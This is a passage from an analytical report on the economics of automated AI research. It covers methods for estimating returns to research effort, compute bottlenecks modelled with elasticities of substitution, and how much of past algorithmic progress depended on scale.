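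This method's weakness is that the analyst has to model luck. Researchers working at the same time might share good and bad luck, or each might have their own. Theory offers little guidance on which to assume, yet the choice substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. For Stockfish, the model also had to allow for rare large jumps like the one in 2020.

Maximum likelihood cannot work for fields with only one average growth rate, so for these Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had to narrow a wide starting range, called a prior. The prior has a large influence on the estimates. It includes a guess at how fast a field would normally progress, and the method tends to attribute progress slower than that guess partly to a low r.

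| Method | Main assumption | US productivity | Computer chess | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of growth rates | Balanced growth, or steadily rising effort and a large λ | 0.27 | 2.4 | 1.51 |
| Research productivity in two decades | λ is 1 | 0.32 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Regression on logarithms | Efficiency rises in every short period | unusable | no estimate | too little data |
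| Maximum likelihood | The model describes luck correctly | 0.25 | 0.83 | too little data |
| Same kind of model with a prior | As above, and the prior is reasonable | not needed | not needed | 1.08 |

The methods nearly agree on US productivity but differ by a factor of almost three on chess. A field that starts far above its balanced path can produce a gap of that size. For example, if a program had Stockfish's fitted exponents and its developers ran 23 per cent more tests each year, its efficiency would grow by about 18 per cent a year on the balanced path. If efficiency instead grew 2.7-fold in the first year or so, the growth rate would fall only slowly, because β is small, and would still be 29 per cent after 11 years. Average growth over the period would be 54 per cent a year. Dividing that by the 23 per cent growth in tests gives an estimate of 2.3 for r, although its true value is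 0.83.

### When progress attracts effort

All of these methods treat research effort as a cause of progress. But laboratories also hire, and investors also pay, when progress looks promising.

Suppose a technology's efficiency doubles in ordinary years and quadruples in good ones, for reasons unrelated to the number of researchers. A laboratory employs 100 researchers in ordinary years and 200 in good ones. The growth rate is twice as high when the staff is twice as large, so a regression that ignores β would estimate λ as 1 when its true value is 0. If the laboratory instead hired more people when progress slowed, and so employed 200 researchers in ordinary years and 100 in good ones, the same regression would estimate λ as −1.

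The growth-rate ratio is also unreliable if funders expand a laboratory's research in proportion to the efficiency of its software, because the two growth rates are then equal and the ratio is 1 whatever the values of λ and β. If the true r were 0.8, progress would gradually slow, but a fall over three years from a threefold yearly gain to a 2.2-fold one would be easy to miss with existing measurements.

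Economists usually deal with this by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research effort. A sudden change in visa rules might serve if it affected only how many researchers a laboratory could hire. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho looked for an instrument for Stockfish and found none that was both plausible and had enough data.

They nonetheless found the clearest link between effort and progress in Stockfish. A model with λ fixed at zero fits the chess data significantly worse than one with λ free (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the model with λ free gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that the other model did. But causation could partly run the other way, if contributors submit more tests when promising ideas are available.

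The same ambiguity arises even with identical AI agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated research runs by AI coding agents, which could stop before using all of the compute budget for each run. Among runs with the same agent and underlying model, those that used more of the budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This doesn't show that more compute would have improved the weaker runs, since an agent may keep going because its search is going well.

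### People and compute rise together

AI laboratories have expanded their staff and computing power at the same time, so an estimate based only on headcount attributes to staff the progress that came from the extra compute.

Suppose research effort is L^0.4 × E^0.6, where L is the number of researchers and E is experimental compute, and λ is 1. Doubling the researchers alone raises the rate of discovery by 32 per cent. Now suppose researchers double and compute quadruples every year. An analyst who has only the headcount will estimate an exponent of 1.6 on researchers instead of 0.4, which implies that doubling the researchers roughly triples the rate of discovery. This error matters for automated research because AI systems would multiply the number of researchers without increasing compute.

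*Estimating Idea Production* uses author counts, which leave out compute. Its median λ is 1.4 for image recognition and 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Leaving out compute would be enough on its own to produce values above 1. The intervals are so wide (0.3 to 6.0 for image recognition) that the true values could also be well below 1.

Other fields have the same gap. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added research equipment and other R&D capital to a model of US patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found that this capital complements researchers, so a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve.

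A regression can include both inputs, but if people and compute have both grown smoothly, it cannot separate their effects any better than it can separate λ from β.

### Errors in the records and short series

Random errors in the effort data make effort look less important than it is. If the errors in a regression are as large as the real fluctuations in effort, the estimated λ is about half its true value, so a true λ of 0.6 is estimated at about 0.3. If β is known, the estimate of r is halved too. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho give patents as an example. A change in patent law can make filings jump without any change in research, and an analyst who uses filings to measure effort will see an apparent surge in research that produced nothing.

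Over a long period, errors that grow with time distort a ratio of growth rates much more than random errors, which have little effect. Suppose research effort rises by 30 per cent a year for ten years. A count of academic authors captures all of it at the start but only half at the end, because commercial laboratories have stopped publishing. The count then grows by only 21 per cent a year, and a true r of 0.8 would be estimated as 1.09.

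The data series are also short. Jones's equation has three unknown constants, and random variation adds at least one more, so an analyst needs at least four periods even with perfect measurements. Growth rates in consecutive years tend to be similar, which reduces the information in each figure. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.7, 12 yearly figures determine the average about as well as three independent ones would. Measuring more often helps less than it seems to. The 255 measurements of Stockfish, for example, cover only 11 years and contain one major change of method. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho chose their 80 per cent cut-off so that the data used to fit the models would include the resulting jump. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would have depended on which model happened to predict the jump better.

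### Fields with good records

Researchers can estimate r only where someone has recorded both effort and results, and those fields may not be typical. Bloom and colleagues say they chose their cases largely based on what data were available. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but the research behind it ranges from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct a series that covered all of it. Cases like this, in which progress comes from many directions at once, tend to be missing from the evidence, and AI software is arguably such a case.

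Estimates of β also depend on the kind of data used. In *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* (2000), Porter and Stern compared the patents that different countries obtained in the United States. They found that research productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas already discovered, which corresponds to a β of about zero. Bloom and colleagues' US data give a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. Part of the difference arises because Porter and Stern measured a stock of patents, while Bloom and colleagues measured the level of productivity.

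A single dataset can support very different values of r. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates, including three sets from Porter and Stern's data. In one set, which allows for ideas crossing borders and for changes over time, the implied β ranges from 0.1 to 0.98. With a λ of 0.5, r would be between 0.5 and 5.

### The case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in a 2025 Epoch AI essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the debate rests on flawed data and a flawed model, and that more analysis of the same data will achieve little.

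Their first complaint is that the data omit some of the research from which AI software borrows ideas. Nearly all current language models use residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip parts of a network, and the idea owes much to work on image recognition. A count of papers on language processing leaves out that work. Counting only one company's staff and chips also omits university research, which is growing more slowly.

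Ho and Whitfill estimate r for language models in two ways, and the results show how much the measure of research input matters. Counting papers gave a central value well above 1, higher than for image recognition. They then used OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025, which grew about 2.3-fold and 3.7-fold a year, and gave compute two thirds of the weight. With software improving threefold a year, this method gives an r of about 0.96. If compute stayed constant and only the number of AI researchers grew, the effective value would be a third of that.

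They object that the output data give only an average rate of software progress, so analysts must assume the rate was constant. Reasoning models may have brought an acceleration that the average does not show.

The objection to the model would remain even with perfect data. Jones wrote his equation for an economy in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and people now apply it to research effort that could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. If effort rose a millionfold overnight while efficiency was tripling every year, the equation with a λ of 0.6 would predict that efficiency doubles in under an hour and a half, less time than many experiments take. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the existing level of software limits the contribution of extra researchers at any moment, but they concede that it is harder to estimate.

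Another objection is that most models count AI researchers without considering how capable they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses this with two elasticities. One describes how better software increases the research that a given stock of chips can do, and the other how it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. Each such addition makes the model more realistic but requires estimating more parameters, and existing data can barely determine the original two.

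Ho and Whitfill propose several kinds of experiment. Researchers could vary the training data and the algorithms separately to measure how much software progress comes from better data. They could assign different researchers random compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improves the software. They could also test whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few organisations can afford runs at the largest scale.

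Randomisation solves the problem of reverse causation because teams get more compute by chance, not because their projects are promising. It also removes the correlation between labour and compute if the experimenter varies both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories do this by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, though they acknowledge that it would be expensive.

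Suppose one group of teams has ordinary resources, a second has twice the researchers, a third has twice the compute, and a fourth has twice both. Compared with the first group, progress is 20 per cent higher with more researchers, 40 per cent higher with more compute and 80 per cent higher with both. The last figure gives a λ of 0.85, since 2^0.85 is 1.8. If the two inputs acted independently, doubling both would raise progress by 68 per cent (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). The extra gain indicates that each input makes the other more useful.

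Such an experiment would measure λ but not β, because a few months of work barely change how hard the next improvement is. To estimate β, an experimenter could start some teams with current software and others with methods from several years ago, and compare how quickly each group improves on its starting point. Results from small teams may also not apply to a whole laboratory, where many more people can duplicate one another's work.

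Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes. One is to use AI agents in place of human researchers, which would also test the kind of labour that would do automated research. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers know their own bottlenecks, but few have seen their resources double while everything else stayed the same, so their answers would be informed guesses.

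No experiment that randomly varies both labour and compute appears to have come out by early October 2026. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how far labour can replace compute depend heavily on the form of their model, and they said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials.

The most closely related work uses AI agents. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which an agent divides a budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them. An experimenter can vary the budget alone, which would show how results grow with total resources, but not how labour and compute contribute separately. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. It gives each AI run the same 40 hours on a single GPU, so it cannot show what more compute would add.

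### What crude estimates can settle

Rough estimates still rule out a good deal. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho needed only a single average growth rate for image recognition to narrow their starting range for r to between 0.8 and 2.4. If the model is roughly right, an r of 0.1 or 10 is very unlikely, and so are the forecasts that depend on such values. Companies and governments also have to plan before anyone runs the experiments. Forethought uses its rough value of r, among other inputs, to estimate a chance of about 60 per cent that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Readers who disagree can see which assumption to dispute.

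The remaining range of estimates for r lies on both sides of 1, and whether r is above or below 1 matters most. Distinguishing an r of 1.2 from an r of 1 with the usual 95 per cent confidence requires a standard error of about 0.1. Even the chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, and that figure covers only chance variation. It does not account for the possibility that effort followed success, that the count missed important research, or that Jones's equation is wrong. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. Missing academic research makes the estimate of r for AI software too low, while ignoring the growth of compute makes the estimated returns to researchers too high, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

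## Experimental compute as a second research input

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, but it does not add chips, which the researchers need to test their ideas. With experimental compute as a second input, the threshold for r depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

### Inputs with fixed exponents

The Cobb-Douglas form gives each input a fixed exponent:

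R = E^a × L^(1−a)

Here L is research labour, E is experimental compute, and a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles R, while doubling labour alone multiplies R by 2^(1−a). If AI systems do all the research, L grows in proportion to A while E stays where it is, and Jones's equation becomes

(1/A) × dA/dt = constant × A^(λ(1−a) − β)

Progress accelerates only if (1−a) × r is above 1, where 1−a is labour's exponent and r measures the returns to labour and compute growing together. If the two inputs matter equally, 1−a is 0.5, so r has to be above 2.

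In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate a from compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of R&D costs, raises the share to about 75 per cent. The threshold for r is then between 2.4 and 4, with 3 at their central value of two thirds. They conclude that all their estimates of r, including those based on paper counts, fall below 1 after this correction. For the paper counts, the correction is right only if the number of papers tracks labour and compute together.

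Even so, under Cobb-Douglas, adding researchers always increases research effort. If a is two thirds, a thousand times as many researchers produce ten times as much effort, and a million times as many produce a hundred times as much.

### When compute sets a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ per cent. Cobb-Douglas assumes that σ is exactly 1. The constant-elasticity form allows other values:

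R = [a × E^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is an exponent, and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas as ρ approaches zero. Suppose E, L and R all equal 1 today. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers rises. With E still at 1, R approaches but never exceeds a^(1/ρ).

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) works through the case where a is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. The ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. The table shows how quickly research effort approaches the ceiling for this and other values of ρ.

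| Researchers multiplied by | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = −0.1 (σ = 0.91) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| No limit | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The figure of 30 depends heavily on two assumptions. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight. If compute's weight were two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the ceiling at the same ρ would be 7.6. Davidson also assumes that progress speeds up in proportion to research effort (λ = 1). With a λ of 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort would speed up progress only 8-fold.

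Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for explosive growth when chips are fixed and AI systems can replace human researchers completely. In the notation used here, r must be above 1 if σ is above 1, and (1−a) × r must be above 1 if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative. They find a negative β implausible because a constant team of human researchers would then be enough for explosive growth.

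Progress can still accelerate temporarily with σ below 1. The percentage rise in R from 1 per cent more labour is 1−a at first and falls as labour becomes abundant. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, this number falls from 0.5 to 0.39 after a tenfold increase in researchers and to 0.20 after a thousandfold increase. Progress accelerates as long as r times this number is above 1.

Davidson expects values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 to make little difference until AI labour is about five orders of magnitude above the human contribution. That seems to understate the effect. By his own formula, a thousandfold rise in researchers speeds up research 10-fold at a ρ of −0.2 and 32-fold at a ρ of 0. The effect on whether research keeps accelerating appears even sooner. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, which are Forethought's median exponents, and labour and compute count equally when full automation begins,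 then at a ρ of −0.2 acceleration stops once the number of researchers has grown 5.4-fold. By then, the growth rate of efficiency has risen only about 4 per cent. The developer would still get a one-off jump in pace from switching to a much larger workforce, but the jump would not sustain itself.

### What four laboratories' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each laboratory chooses its mix of inputs to minimise cost, then

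ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Suppose the wage quadruples relative to the price of compute. A laboratory that responds by using 16 times as much compute per employee has a σ of 2, and one that only doubles its compute per employee has a σ of 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each laboratory was probably using, adjusted for computing speed. They based wages on staff costs in DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They compared each laboratory with itself over time, so lasting differences between laboratories do not affect the result.

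Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the laboratories increased their compute per employee more than proportionally. If this estimate is right, AI labour can largely replace extra compute, and acceleration requires only that r be above 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other specification replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. As models grow, testing whether an idea works on the newest ones takes more compute. This version adds training compute to the equation and gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also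 grows.

The two results differ because one prices compute by the calculation and the other by the near-frontier experiment. Calculations became cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, compute's share of spending increased. If compute became cheaper, that increase suggests that it can replace labor, but if compute became more expensive, it suggests that laboratories cannot do without it.

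The second estimate uses weaker data, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they say could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from each side leaves only headcount to explain, so a σ near zero means that headcount hardly responded to relative prices beyond what training compute already explains.

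Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the specifications. The baseline has better data, they point out, but adding training compute to a correct baseline should not have changed σ. That test loses much of its force here, because training compute is built into the quantity that the equation explains and could change the estimate whichever model is right. They list other reasons for caution:

- the sample covers only four firms over a few years;
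- most of the variation comes from laboratories scaling up training compute;
- wages and hiring may influence each other;
- the model treats all researchers as equally good.

Using local wage levels as an instrument left the two estimates far apart, at 2.77 and 0.13.

They describe the results of their other checks as qualitatively similar. That is generous for the baseline, where σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10) when they changed how they calculated the price of compute. The new estimate is below 1 but statistically compatible with 1. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of about 330.

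### Manufacturing as a base rate

Some critics of the acceleration argument use estimates of σ from other industries because there is no reliable estimate for AI research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites Oberfield and Raval's estimate that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. It argues that a value this low would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. The formula supports this for moderate returns. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, roughly the manufacturing value, acceleration ends before a tenfold rise for any r below about 3.5.

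Epoch AI adds that AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields it has studied, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, also reads the match between software progress and hardware growth as a sign that research effort and compute are complements. The match is weak evidence, since rising investment could have driven both. Epoch AI concedes that all its evidence is low-quality and that σ in AI research could be 1 or more, but it considers an acceleration from software alone unlikely by default.

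Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, equivalent to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, they imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He gives several reasons for not carrying these numbers over to AI research:

- The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by orders of magnitude.
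- Most of them measure the effect over a short period, and longer studies find higher values. Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to their new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
- They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

If the objection about extrapolation is right and nobody has tested the formula so far outside the observed range, the true ceiling could be lower than the formula gives as well as higher.

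Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings look too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress more than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that they could not exceed 30-fold. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do. It could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the code more efficient. A washing-machine factory could save much less in these ways. But these are informed guesses about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

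### Whether experiments get cheaper

The savings matter because research depends on how many experiments the chips can run. If better software halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Suppose a doubling of efficiency multiplies the number of possible experiments by 2^m. If m is 1, labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, and so does R, so the threshold for r is again 1, whatever σ is. If σ is below 1 and m is between 0 and 1, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually limit progress. The long-run threshold for r then rises to 1/m, so if m is 0.5, r has to be above 2.

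There are two reasons to doubt that m is 1. Experiments mostly use compute for training, while AI researchers use it for inference, and better software may not improve both equally. More seriously, useful experiments may have to stay close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better software would then not increase the number of useful experiments, because it raises the effective compute of the experiments and of the training runs by the same factor. A developer could avoid this for a while by holding its models' capability constant and training them with less and less compute.

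Davidson answers that if the argument about near-frontier experiments were right, software progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. However, a laboratory whose total compute grows as fast as its training runs can still run as many of these experiments as before. The world total could therefore have fallen without a drop at the laboratories that make most of the progress.

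*TasteVal* provides some recent evidence on what AI researchers do with a fixed stock of chips. Claude Opus 5.0 scored higher the more text it generated during its research. In one setting, it could not go idle between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Before an experiment, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Careful thought can apparently get more out of the same experiments, but the thinking also runs on chips, so some of the gain comes from using more compute outside the experiments.

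*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested the opposite change, giving an AI agent better hardware. It reran eight research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of the less powerful A6000. Quality did not improve consistently, and the average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper concludes that poor experiment design, not compute, is the limiting factor. The constant-elasticity formula predicts this result when good research labour is scarce. The result doesn't show that compute would remain plentiful once AI systems designed experiments well.

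People who work in the field disagree about compute too. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some interviewees saw the limit as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and he considers the value of 0 in Forethought's earlier report probably a bit too high. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed. They think an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they say nobody yet knows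 whether experiments will need this. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and they may get better at it.

Small experiments are of little use, though, for improvements that appear only at large scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic changes that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. For such changes, m would be close to zero.

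## Gains that appear only in larger training runs

Some methods save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. A developer that already uses such a method will see its measured efficiency rise each time it trains a bigger model, even if its researchers discover nothing new. Every estimate of r so far treats research effort as the source of growth in algorithmic efficiency, so these gains are counted as returns to research. They would stop when training runs stopped growing. If they make up much of past progress, the historical r is too high for predicting what automated researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

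### Removing one improvement at a time

The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient over the decade to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his co-authors tried to account for that total by measuring how much individual inventions contributed. They started with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In each experiment, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

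Most of the modern components made little difference. The current way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient as the original way, and a newer activation function (a formula applied inside each layer) made it 1.17 times as efficient. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 per cent. The largest gains came from changes to the step that rescales the numbers passing between layers (1.87 times) and to the rule that updates the parameters (1.67 times).

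The gains also overlap. If their separate effects multiplied, four improvements made since 2017 would make training 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. The study also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers liken the ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

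Some changes are hard to test in small models, so the researchers used published estimates of their effects. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Including them brings the total explained gain to a factor of about 76 and leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

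### The Transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and his co-authors then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. For each design they fitted

prediction error = floor + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, the floor is the error that no model can avoid, and a is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

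The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an error of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating gives a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and above 1,000 for those of 2023. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the gains from those improvements hardly depend on scale.

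The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. The 2020 recipe wastes more compute as training runs grow, so switching to the newer one saves more in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates this gain from a formula instead of measuring it, and assumes that developers followed the two recipes in turn.

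The table shows how much each change contributes at 2023 compute levels. Because the gains multiply, it gives each contribution as a share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute as the Chinchilla study advises | 3.7 | 16% |
| All changes that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
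| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the same laboratory, gives 91 per cent for the larger training runs of 2025. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the difference.

It is much more certain that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale than how large that advantage is at the frontier. The frontier estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would put the total gain between 485 and 35,860, although the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, because machine-learning researchers spent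 years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the study for progress of about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. The study's current version implies slower progress between 2012 and 2023. The 3,360-fold total equals 2.1-fold a year. For training runs of 10^16 calculations, the total is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved over the same period.

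A researcher who measures progress against an old baseline can therefore record steady gains without any new ideas. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with about four times as much compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, but it would remain twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Suppose that research effort also triples every year but produces no discoveries. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would still calculate an r of ln 1.63 / ln 3, or 0.44.

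### Which advances need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort advances into compute-dependent ones, which help most in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. They estimate the gains mostly from the papers that introduced each method. The Transformer (20- to 50-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs (7- to 11-fold) are compute-dependent. Rotary embeddings, the current way of encoding word order, and layer normalisation are compute-independent, and each gives a gain of about 1.7-fold. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the advances with the largest gains tend to need large training runs, but that progress would continue even if compute stopped growing.

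Their own experiments only partly support this division. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention, which lets each word look at only some of the earlier words, was about half as efficient as the baseline in the smaller model and nearly equal to it in the larger one. This fits the definition of a compute-dependent method, but sparse attention had not yet produced any benefit. The compute-independent methods helped less in the larger model, where three of them combined gave a 1.8-fold gain, compared with 3.5-fold in the smaller one. The experiments cannot show whether this decline would continue, because the two sizes are close together and both models were trained for a fixed number of steps.

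*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that estimate the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold in large training runs and find that it keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the historical share of 88 per cent understates the role of scale. Forethought also expects reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced much of the recent progress in reasoning, to depend on scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

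### Two equations for capability

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two ways in which algorithms and training compute could combine. The usual equation multiplies them:

C = A × T

Here C is capability and T is training compute. Their alternative is an extreme case of dependence on scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and then have no effect until compute catches up. The table starts with A and T both at 100, raises A tenfold with T fixed, and then raises T tenfold as well.

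| | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| A = 100, T = 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A = 1,000, T = 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| A = 1,000, T = 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With compute fixed, a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold under the usual equation and not at all under the alternative. When compute then rises tenfold, capability rises a hundredfold under the alternative because the larger training run also makes the earlier algorithmic improvement usable. Both equations give the same capability in the starting and final rows, so a history in which algorithms and compute rose together could not show which is right. With a different starting point, such as A at 10 and T at 100, raising A tenfold would have raised capability tenfold under both equations.

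Cunningham and colleagues consider the usual equation conclusively refuted, because progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. But the measurements don't fit the alternative either, in which better algorithms help only with more compute. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM even in very small runs, though better algorithms help less there than at the frontier.

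### Software and hardware rising together

According to Besiroglu, software progress matched hardware growth both before and after deep learning became dominant, and in other kinds of software as well. He takes this as a sign that researchers need compute for their experiments, but the same match would appear if improvements they had already found produced gains only in larger training runs.

Under the alternative equation, when algorithms are ahead of compute, capability C equals T × T, where T is training compute. The residual method divides capability by training compute, so it gives T. The analyst would then report that software had improved exactly as fast as training compute grew, whatever the researchers had been doing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the training compute of notable models. Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency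 gains is well below that, at 2.7-fold a year, so growth in compute alone does not determine the rate of efficiency gains.

The same thing can happen in software that involves no training. Suppose a program that sorts a list takes n² steps for n items, and a better program takes n × log₂(n). The better program is about 100 times as fast on a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast on a million. Faster computers let people work on larger problems, which makes the same discovery worth more.

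Software progress matches hardware progress less closely than this suggests, though. Linear programming solvers became about nine times as fast over 20 years, while hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have become about a thousand times as fast. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho derived the rate of software progress for SAT solvers from Moore's law, so the match is built into their estimate.

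### Whether researchers would look elsewhere

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that progress has favoured large training runs because researchers were looking for methods suited to them. Laboratories expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked better at larger scale. They had little reason to look for methods that would need far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. Economists call this effect of incentives on research directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do, and so might AI systems given a fixed amount of compute.

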